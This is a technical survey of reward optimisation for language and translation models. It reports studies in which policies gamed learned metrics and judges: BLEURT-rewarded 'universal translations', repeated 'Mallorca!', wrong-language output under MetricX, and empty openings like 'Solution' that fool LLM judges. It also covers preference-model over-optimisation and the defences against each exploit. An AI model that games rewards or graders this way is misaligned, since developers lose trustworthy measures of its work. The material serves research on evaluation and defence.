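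The policy gradient explains why. It makes whatever the model has just written more likely, in proportion to the reward. Suppose the reward is always 1 and the model writes "yes" with probability 0.9. Nine updates in ten then make "yes" more likely, and one makes it less likely. That one is nine times as strong, so the effects cancel on average. But a translation model rarely meets the same context more than a handful of times in training, and in a handful of samples it will mostly see the common case. (With a baseline of 1, a constant reward would cause no updates.)

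In a second simulation, the reward was 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most probable at the start, and 0 for all others. REINFORCE made the correct token the most probable within 100,000 updates only if that token had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. In a real German–English model, the reference's token ranked fourth or lower in about half of the cases where it was not the most probable. When Choshen and colleagues trained that model on BLEU, its BLEU score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73.

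In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Kiegeland and Kreutzer disputed this conclusion. They tried more settings, including adaptation to a new kind of text, and found that the results depended on how much the model explores and how the rewards are scaled. They argued that the model can learn from the reward. The starting model matters under both sides' findings, because a policy gradient can reinforce a good text only if the model sometimes writes it.

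### One metric at a time

Yan and colleagues compared metrics by training translation models on each one. They first trained ordinary models to translate German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English. They then continued with minimum risk training, using one metric as the reward, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric. The metrics were BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET, UniTE and BARTScore. UniTE is a learned metric built on the same language model as COMET, and BARTScore scores a translation by the probability that the language model BART assigns to it.

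The table shows the English–German results as percentage changes from the scores after ordinary training. A fall of more than 100% means the score went below zero.

| Trained on | Updates to peak | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BERTScore | 100 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| COMET | 550 | +13.4 | −14.8 | −3.0 | +13.4 |
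| UniTE (reference only) | 400 | +19.1 | −31.7 | −11.5 | +2.7 |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | +15.0 | −100 | −107 | −435 |
| BARTScore | 1,950 | +92.2 | −100 | −177 | −574 |

Training on BERTScore left the other metrics roughly unchanged or slightly higher. In all six translation directions, training on COMET raised COMET and lowered BLEU, by between 3% and 15%. UniTE rose along with COMET, but this is weak evidence of better translations, because the two metrics are built on the same language model and probably share some errors.

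The model's BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and staff and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit". For another 386, it produced a version that differs by one capital letter. The text's BLEURT score was 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score well against any reference.

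Entropy measures how varied the outputs are. If all 3,003 outputs differ, as the human references do, the entropy is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55 bits. After the BLEURT training, the entropy of the model's outputs was 6.58 bits, the same as if it had been choosing at random among about 96 sentences.

Training on BARTScore produced a cruder failure. The German–English model often answered with the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

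#### Why these outputs scored well

The English–German training data contained many similar hotel reviews, so the translation model could easily produce sentences like them. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT does not penalise these sentences because its training data overlap with translation corpora of this kind. The synthetic sentences used in its first training stage may have amplified the bias.

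This explains why the outputs mention a hotel better than it explains their scores. A metric trained on many hotel reviews might well score one too highly against another, but scoring one at 0.87 against "123" is a much larger error. Yan and colleagues base their explanation on the resemblance between the outputs and the corpus, and they did not test it by retraining BLEURT without such sentences.

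The paper attributes the problem with BARTScore to its design. A metric based on probability tends to favour text that is easy to generate, such as "Mallorca! Mallorca!", after which the next word is easy to predict. The paper also tests a variant that measures how probable the reference is, given the translation. With this variant, the model learned to add certain endings to a correct translation without lowering the score.

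#### Differences between languages

BLEURT caused severe damage only when the model translated out of English. These are the changes, in per cent, after training on BLEURT in each direction:

| Direction | Updates to peak | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German | 5,750 | +15.0 | −100 | −435 |
| English–Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0 | −97 | −349 |
| English–Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2 | −51 | −8 |
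| Chinese–English | 550 | +1.7 | −7 | +12 |
| Finnish–English | 250 | +0.3 | −4 | +1 |
| German–English | 100 | +0.4 | −1 | +3 |

One plausible reason is that BLEURT began as an English metric and was probably trained more on English ratings than on others. But the number of updates also differs greatly. BLEURT scores for translation into English rose by less than 2% and stopped rising within 550 updates, so the training may not have reached English sentences that exploit BLEURT. That is reassuring for anyone who trains the same way, but it doesn't show that no such sentences exist.

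The good results for BLEU and BERTScore need the same caution. In every translation direction, BLEU peaked after at most 200 updates and BERTScore after at most 300. For English–German, the best model by BLEU was the starting model, so the row of zeros in the first table reflects no training. Yan and colleagues had chosen each starting model by its BLEU score, which left little room for further training to improve it. Their experiment therefore involved hardly any optimisation of these two metrics, and it can't show how reliable they would be with more.

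People did not rate any of the translations. A hotel review is clearly a wrong translation even without ratings, but the COMET result is harder to interpret. A model that gains 13% on COMET and loses 15% on BLEU may have learned to paraphrase well, or only to score well on COMET. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing metrics with one another can't reveal a fault that they all share.

#### Two repairs

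Yan and colleagues found two ways to prevent the collapse of the English–German model. One was to bring back ordinary training, which compares the model with the reference word by word:

loss = λ × risk + (1 − λ) × ordinary loss.

A model that turns everything into a hotel review now has a high ordinary loss. At λ = 0.4 or 0.6, scores rose on the learned metrics, which are trained on human ratings, and stayed level on the others. Stopping the BLEURT training before the collapse raised the learned metrics more but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

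The other fix was to train the model on two metrics at once. Adding BERTScore to BLEURT worked, and Yan and colleagues credit the word-level information BERTScore supplies. But adding COMET, which compares whole sentences, also worked, and it raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5% each. The second metric may only need to give the universal translations a low score, which COMET clearly did. With either pair, the entropy of the outputs returned to 11.55 bits.

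### Human judgements of BLEURT training

An earlier experiment with BLEURT had better results, and this time people judged them. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained models to translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English.

For each sentence, their program generated ten candidates by beam search and picked the ones with the highest and lowest reward. Training then compared the model's own scores s for these two:

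loss = max(0, m − s(best) + s(worst)).

With a margin m of 0.1, the loss is 0.15 if the model scores the best candidate at −0.50 and the worst at −0.45. Once the best candidate's score is at least 0.1 higher than the worst's, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. The method uses less memory than minimum risk training, which needs the model's scores for every candidate.

| Language | BLEU, ordinary | BLEU, trained on BLEU | BLEU, trained on BLEURT | BLEURT, ordinary | BLEURT, trained on BLEU | BLEURT, trained on BLEURT |
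| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

Training on smoothed BLEU added less than a point of BLEU in every case. Shu and colleagues point out that BLEU often gives beam search candidates the same score. If two candidates differ only in words that the reference lacks, their scores are equal and training favours neither. This may also partly explain why BLEU stopped rising so soon in Yan and colleagues' experiment, which used beam search too. BLEURT gives such candidates different scores, so a model can learn more from them, but it also has more ways to raise its score without improving its text.

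Crowd workers then compared translations from the German, Russian and Japanese models. For each pair of models, three workers judged each of 50 sentences per language. The figures show the share of majority votes that the first model won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEURT training against ordinary | 24% to 22% | 21% to 21% | 23% to 17% |
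| BLEU training against ordinary | 26% to 16% | 21% to 17% | 22% to 16% |
| BLEURT training against BLEU training | 27% to 23% | 23% to 23% | 25% to 22% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT training improves adequacy and coverage (how much of the source's information survives), but their data hardly support this. With about 150 sentences per comparison, sampling error alone typically moves the gap between wins and losses by about 5 points. On every criterion, the BLEU-trained model beat the ordinary model by at least as much as the BLEURT-trained model did, although they present it as the weaker of the two.

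It is safer to conclude only that workers saw no clear harm. For Japanese, BLEURT training lowered BLEU by 8 points, and people usually notice a difference of 3. Yet the workers were almost evenly divided, with 26% against 29% on adequacy and 22% against 20% on coverage. They judged mainly by comparing each translation with the reference, because few could read the source.

Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 while BLEU had fallen by at least 3%. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about as good and 5 worse. Most of the improvements were words closer in meaning to the reference, such as "latest" instead of "modern" where the reference had "recent". They also noticed that BLEURT was weak on rare words, since changing only a basketball player's surname could alter the score considerably.

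The results of the two BLEURT experiments are consistent. Shu and colleagues translated only into English, and Yan and colleagues also saw no collapse in that direction. Shu and colleagues also checked the model on separate data every 20 updates, and their training usually converged within one or two passes through the training set.

### BLEU as a reward for instruction following

Given this history, BLEU was an unlikely reward for a chat assistant. Chang and colleagues tried it after finding that it matched users' choices nearly as often as a preference model did.

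They collected 50,000 instructions, mostly writing tasks, each with a reference answer. People had written 45% of these answers and language models the rest. They took the 5,000 instructions on which the model's answers had the lowest BLEU and trained on them for one pass with GRPO, using groups of eight answers per instruction. For comparison, they used the same method with two other rewards, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter preference model and random numbers. They also trained models directly on the reference answers.

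The table shows averages over four benchmarks of user requests, on a scale from 0 to 100, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, preference model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary training, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
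| Ordinary training, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on BLEU worked nearly as well as training it on the preference model. The fastest BLEU program scored each answer in 0.8 milliseconds, while the preference model took 39.

The results with random rewards show that the content of the reward mattered here. This addresses the objection that Choshen and colleagues raised about translation. If the gains had come merely from concentrating probability on tokens the model already favoured, random rewards should have produced similar gains. Instead, the larger Qwen model gained 1 point with random rewards and the smaller one lost more than 4.

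One pattern does look like the effect Choshen and colleagues described. After training on BLEU, the 7-billion-parameter model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the smaller Qwen model did so in 52%. Fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so BLEU is very unlikely to have rewarded it. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from the models' original training.

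For both Qwen models, ordinary training scored higher than GRPO with BLEU when the two had the same number of updates. Ordinary training scored lower when each had one pass through the data, but one pass of GRPO involves 1,250 updates, more than one pass of ordinary training. A developer who already has the reference answers could therefore have got equal or better benchmark scores by training on them directly.

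The judge is also a language model, and it may be biased toward some of the same surface features as the preference model. Formatting such as headings and bold type appeared in 91% of answers after preference-model training, 71% after BLEU training, and 48% after one pass of ordinary training.

#### Factual accuracy

Chang and colleagues used a program called VeriScore to score the 7-billion-parameter models' answers to factual questions. VeriScore splits each answer into single claims, searches the web for each one, and combines the share of supported claims with a measure of whether the answer contains enough of them.

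| Test set | Ordinary, one pass | Preference model | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

Measured by VeriScore, BLEU training did best on two test sets and tied with the preference model on the third. Each set has only 100 or 200 questions, so the leads of 2 to 4 points are uncertain. VeriScore also checks whether claims are supported, not whether they answer the question, and its verdicts can contradict each other. For example, when asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka and added that she was still alive in October 2023. VeriScore marked the claim that she was alive then as unsupported, but marked the claim that she was the oldest living person as supported.

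#### The human test

Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from the two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on BLEU and the other on the preference model. Both annotators were co-authors of the study, but they had not set up the test or seen any outputs before. They did not know which model had written which answer, and Chang and colleagues had removed openings such as "Certainly!" that might have identified the model.

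The first annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the preference model's in 67.5% of cases, and the second did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. The second annotator preferred the preference model's answer in the other 47.5%, so if that annotator called more than 5% of the pairs ties, the BLEU-trained model lost more often than it won. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) in the 63 cases where both had a clear preference.

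The test makes a severe failure unlikely, since even these two readers would have noticed answers that just strung together likely phrases. But it is too small to show that the two rewards are equally good.

#### What may make BLEU work here

One advantage of BLEU over BLEURT as a target is that it has no universal translations for a model to find, because no fixed text can share long runs of words with every reference. The surest way to raise a BLEU score is to write something closer to the reference or, at the extreme, to copy it. That would explain why the results resemble those of ordinary training on the same answers. It also means the reward can be only as good as the references.

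Chang and colleagues tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hard instructions with different references. The original references gave a benchmark average of 45.3. A single reference by o4-mini gave 42.9, by Claude 42.4, and by DeepSeek 41.2. References by Gemini gave 34.6, hardly above the starting model's 34.3. Gemini is a capable writer, but its answers averaged 670 tokens and the training limited the model to 512, so the model probably could not match many of them.

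The choice of instructions mattered as much. The model reached 45.3 when it trained on the 1,000 hardest instructions (those where its BLEU had been lowest), 40.7 with a random 1,000, and 33.4 with the 1,000 easiest. On easy instructions the answers already resemble the references, and small differences in overlap may reflect quality only weakly. For training on the preference model, selecting the hard instructions with BLEU gave about the same result as selecting them with the preference model itself.

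The starting model has to be good enough to produce some answers worth reinforcing. The Qwen models could probably already follow instructions to some extent. Llama could not, so Chang and colleagues first gave it ordinary training on the whole pool, and training it on BLEU then added only 3 points. The translation models in Choshen and colleagues' study were far smaller and had been trained on far less text.

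Finally, the model trained for only one pass through 5,000 instructions, which gave it little time to learn to exploit BLEU's errors. Chang and colleagues say they did not explore longer training. They also chose mostly writing tasks, which suit BLEU much better than mathematics does.

### Quality estimation and the wrong language

Quality estimation metrics need no reference translation, so they can reward translations of any sentence. This makes them attractive for languages with few existing translations, but it also leaves the model without a reference to guide it during training. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model built for translation between about 100 languages, with only the source-based form of MetricX as the reward. The share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% before this training to 92.43% afterwards.

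The failure comes from the reward, because MetricX takes the source and the translation as input but not the language the user asked for. Liu and colleagues give the example of an English sentence about gymnastics that a model had to translate into Chinese. MetricX scores range from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). A Korean translation scored −2.36, and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training scored −2.05, the best of the three.

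In a preliminary experiment, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, exploited the metric in another way, by writing its translation twice. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and the second copy looked like a reference that matched the translation perfectly. The model did this in 100% of cases, while the larger models never did.

#### The added checks

Liu and colleagues kept MetricX and added two checks. A program that identifies languages first reads the translation. If the language is wrong, the reward is −25, whatever MetricX says. If it is right, the reward is

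MetricX score + 20 × word alignment.

The word alignment score resembles BERTScore but compares text across two languages. A multilingual model turns each word of the source and the translation into a vector, and the program links words whose vectors are similar enough. The score is the F1 of these links. Invented material lowers precision, and omissions lower recall. A translation with a MetricX score of −3 and an alignment of 0.8 would have a combined score of −3 + 16 = 13.

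Word alignment gives a model a new way to raise its score by copying words from the source, because a copied word aligns perfectly with itself. Liu and colleagues therefore use another program to find stretches of text in a different language and hide them before running the other checks.

The table shows the effect of each addition. The last two columns are averages for translation from seven languages, with outputs in the wrong language given xCOMET's lowest score.

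| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU on pieces of words | xCOMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

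In the third row, the language check solved the obvious problem and xCOMET rose by 5 points over the starting model. But BLEU fell by more than 3 points, which a developer who looked only at xCOMET would have missed. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to translations that add material. Length alone can't fully explain it, since the starting model's outputs were slightly longer. xCOMET, a learned metric like MetricX, apparently did not penalise whatever had gone wrong. Adding word alignment brought BLEU above its original level and barely lowered xCOMET.

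Liu and colleagues chose the weight of 20 by BLEU on the validation data, reasoning that their training might have inflated the neural metrics. As the weight rose from 0 to 20, BLEU rose from 12.88 to 19.71 while xCOMET fell from 73.58 to 72.53. At 25, both scores were lower than at 20. Choosing by BLEU is sensible, but it means that BLEU is no longer an independent check on the final model.

Part of the benefit did not require reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues also sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest combined reward, and used it as the reference for ordinary training. In the main test, which covered 1,414 language directions, this raised BLEU from 17.27 to 18.82, and GRPO with the same reward raised it to 19.49. The gap was wider on xCOMET, where the simpler method scored 67.27 and GRPO scored 71.34.

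Human evaluators compared the model trained with the complete reward against the starting model in two language pairs. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the starting model in 24%, with 34% ties. For English–Kannada, they preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and the starting model in 10%, with 39% ties. Their judgements confirmed that the complete reward improved these translations. They did not evaluate the model trained with the language check alone, so the evidence that word alignment was worth adding comes from the metrics.

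## Training a model on a preference model

In the late 2010s, ROUGE was the usual reward for training summarisation models, although people often gave low ratings to summaries with high ROUGE scores. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) replaced it with a reward learned from human judgements. They used 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, each rated by five crowd workers. On these summaries, rankings by ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR correlated only weakly (about 0.3) with rankings by human rating. For each metric, more than half of the summaries with good scores did not get good ratings from the workers.

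The best reward learned by Böhm and colleagues had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings. It used a small network to score each summary from BERT's vectors for the article and the summary, without a reference. Böhm and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and used the Bradley-Terry loss, which generally worked better than predicting the ratings directly.

They then took a system that selects sentences from an article and rephrases them, and trained the selecting part once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned reward. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. Summaries from the version trained on the learned reward averaged 2.20, compared with 1.75 for the ROUGE-trained version. They were rated higher for 75% of the articles, and the ROUGE-trained summaries were rated higher for 15%. The ROUGE-trained version did better on ROUGE-L,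 scoring 38.5 against 37.5. Repetition may explain some of the difference in ratings, since six of the ROUGE-trained summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the others. Although the sample is small, the difference in ratings is large.

### Human feedback on a larger scale

Stiennon and colleagues used far more human judgements and much larger models. They trained policies with PPO to maximise their preference model's score, minus a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the summaries of the policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%.

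The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and the preference model had a bias towards length, so some of the gain might have come from length. Correcting for length reduced the preference for the trained policies' summaries by about 5 percentage points, but labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that policy's lead over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

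Labellers also gave the larger policy's summaries the top mark of 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the imitation-trained model and 23% for the human summaries. The improvement was greatest in coverage. The policy's summaries of news articles, which it had never trained on, were almost as good as those of a model trained on news summaries, although only about half as long.

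These results are good evidence that a preference model can be a useful training target, because people judged the outcome, but they don't show that collecting preferences was the best use of the labellers' time. Stiennon and colleagues lacked the resources to have people spend the same effort writing excellent summaries for ordinary training, so nobody knows how well that would have worked.

### When a higher score means a worse summary

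To find out how far they could optimise the score, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak. Labellers again compared the policies' summaries with the human ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, they improved less than the preference model predicted and then became worse. Eventually, higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

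The experiment used an earlier version of the preference model than the one behind the 61% result, so it doesn't show where the final version would have failed. It also covers a very wide range, including one policy with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. By the standard formula, best-of-N selection would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples to move that far, so PPO can reach texts that no practical amount of sampling would find.

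### A formula for over-optimisation

Measuring such curves with people is expensive because each point needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with a preference model of 6 billion parameters, the gold model, and treated its judgements as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller preference models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

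Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations. They chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

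#### Finding the peak

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N, and that the proxy's own score rises by 1.5 for each unit of d. (All three values are invented.) The slope of the gold score is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β = 2. The gold score therefore peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples:

| Samples | KL divergence | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
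| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 6.0 | 0 |

A developer who saw only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at 147 samples. At 24 million, the proxy score has risen by 6, but the real gain has disappeared.

The two constants correspond roughly to two kinds of error. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α (here 1) and the slope of the proxy score (here 1.5) to random error in the proxy. Only β makes the gold score fall, and they attribute it mostly to texts unlike those in the proxy's training data.

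For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, the peak is at d = 7.4, with a KL divergence of 55 nats and a gold score of 1.11. In this example, reinforcement learning moves the policy about 14 times as far as best-of-N for a similar gain. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence, and they advise against comparing the two methods by KL divergence. The methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score.

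#### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, which accounted for nearly all of their benefit in reinforcement learning, because α hardly depended on proxy size. Small changes in β have large effects. In the example, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to 15.6 and raises the best gold score from 1.11 to 1.88.

More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons made a difference, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

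The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less. Both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, so it worked like stopping the training early. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says instead that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues did not find this, but they warn that their result may depend on their training settings.

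#### What a synthetic judge cannot show

A synthetic judge can score a wrong answer above the correct one, as the gold model did for one riddle in the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, as expected from over-optimisation. But with 30,000, it chose a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

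The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, including its errors. The gold model and the proxies are all GPT-3 models with an added output, so they probably share some errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error will appear to improve. By human judgement, over-optimisation could therefore begin earlier than the formulas suggest. The gold model also always preferred the answer it scored higher, while real labellers are inconsistent. Gao and colleagues add that labellers may choose answers that only look good, which their set-up cannot detect.

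Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human judges, so it is not an artefact of the method. The values of α and β, however, may depend on the method and are not a sound basis for deciding how long to train a real assistant.

#### Later formulas

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate preference model to exploit. The formula still fitted well. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human ones. Correcting for length during training did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

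*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the formula. The new formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, but the judge was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters.

Human ratings return in Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They wanted to forecast, before any optimisation, how much people would gain from it. For small changes they derive

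gain = A√KL + B × KL.

A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human scores, times the standard deviation of the human scores. B is a correction that depends on how good the texts with high proxy scores are. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore lead to different gains. The formula has the same form as the one for best-of-N, with A in place of α and −B in place of β.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the texts in several collections of rated summaries, translations and stories. They then predicted how much human ratings would improve if high-scoring texts among the other 70% were given more weight. The predictions were more accurate with both A and B than with A alone. But they tested only KL divergences up to 0.1, and choosing the better of two samples already gives a divergence of 0.19. The method doesn't predict where quality peaks. In the one test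 where they trained a model, using DPO, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would give, and it was measured with a reward model rather than human ratings.

### Does accuracy on a benchmark predict the result of training?

Developers usually choose a preference model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers with known rankings. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the model must find the one good answer among four.

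Reward models with higher benchmark accuracy also tended to do better at best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from the same language model, on tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and its average result on these tests was 0.87.

A reward model's benchmark score was a poor guide to how well it worked in PPO. The same policy was trained with each of 17 reward models, and the results were averaged over nine tests. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well if they suited the policy. Reward models did not suit it if they were built from a different line of language models or trained on different kinds of prompts, and some of these gave clearly worse results despite top benchmark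 scores.

No people judged the outcomes. Malik and colleagues also reported the best version saved during each PPO run, so a policy that improved and later collapsed would still count as a success. Their results show how much a reward model can help but give little evidence of how soon it fails.

*R-Align* (2026) followed two whole training runs of the same policy, which had 8 billion parameters. One run used rewards from the language model Qwen3-14B and the other used rewards from RRM-32B. These two judges had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Judges with similar accuracy can therefore produce very different results, though a comparison of only two judges can't establish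 how often this happens.

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations of Chinese video subtitles from those of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The reward model was right 99.5% of the time. When they used it to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the reward kept rising, but Qwen2.5-7B learned to add content missing from the source. By GPT-4o's ratings, the translations first improved and then got worse. The training had no KL penalty, which may have hastened the failure.

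*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a reason for such mismatches. Benchmarks test a reward model on answers by other models, but during training it scores only the policy's own answers. The subtitle reward model had learned to recognise the policy's original style of translation and had no examples of what the policy would write later.

Accuracy also does not measure the size of the differences between scores. According to Malik and colleagues, the same paper found that the spread of a reward model's scores for one prompt also affects training. Suppose two models rank four answers identically, but one scores them from 0.3 to 0.9 and the other from 0.59 to 0.61. Their accuracy is the same, but the second produces a much weaker policy gradient, so the policy learns more slowly. GRPO should avoid this problem because it divides each score's difference from the mean by the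 standard deviation of the scores.

### Empty answers that fool an LLM judge

An LLM judge can agree closely with people and still accept an answer with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a policy to answer reasoning questions, using Qwen2.5-72B as a judge that compared each answer with a reference and replied yes or no. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the policy had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

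They then gave ten empty answers of this kind, including a colon and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The agreement column below shows each judge's Cohen's kappa with human verdicts on 500 ordinary answers. The last two columns show how often each judge accepted an empty answer, on average and for the worst combination of answer and question set.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Accepted on average | Accepted at worst |
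| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people better than the smaller model in its family did, but accepted empty answers five times as often. The 500 answers did not reveal this weakness because they came from a language model that was trying to solve the problems. Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 accepted empty answers less often on average, at 12.4% and 6.0%, but each accepted them more than a third of the time for at least one combination.

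Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt worked much better for mathematics, where the judge can just compare the answer with the reference. On one set of problems, it cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 78.7% to 2.8%.

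The most effective remedy was retraining the judge, which produced the last model in the table. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. The new judge rejected nearly all the empty answers, although none of the ten were in the added examples. Its agreement with human verdicts, which the researchers supplied themselves, matched GPT-4o's.

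These results all concern questions with a reference answer. A judge of open-ended writing has no reference to compare against, so it could be easier to fool, but these tests don't measure that. The repair also covers only one kind of trick. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing phrases that imitate the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result.

### Defences

#### Several preference models

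An ensemble is a group of preference models whose scores a developer combines, for example by averaging them. As with combined metrics, the benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If five models have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.2, averaging reduces the variance of the error by 64%, but if the correlation is 0.8, the reduction is only 16%. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to have errors with a correlation closer to 0.8.

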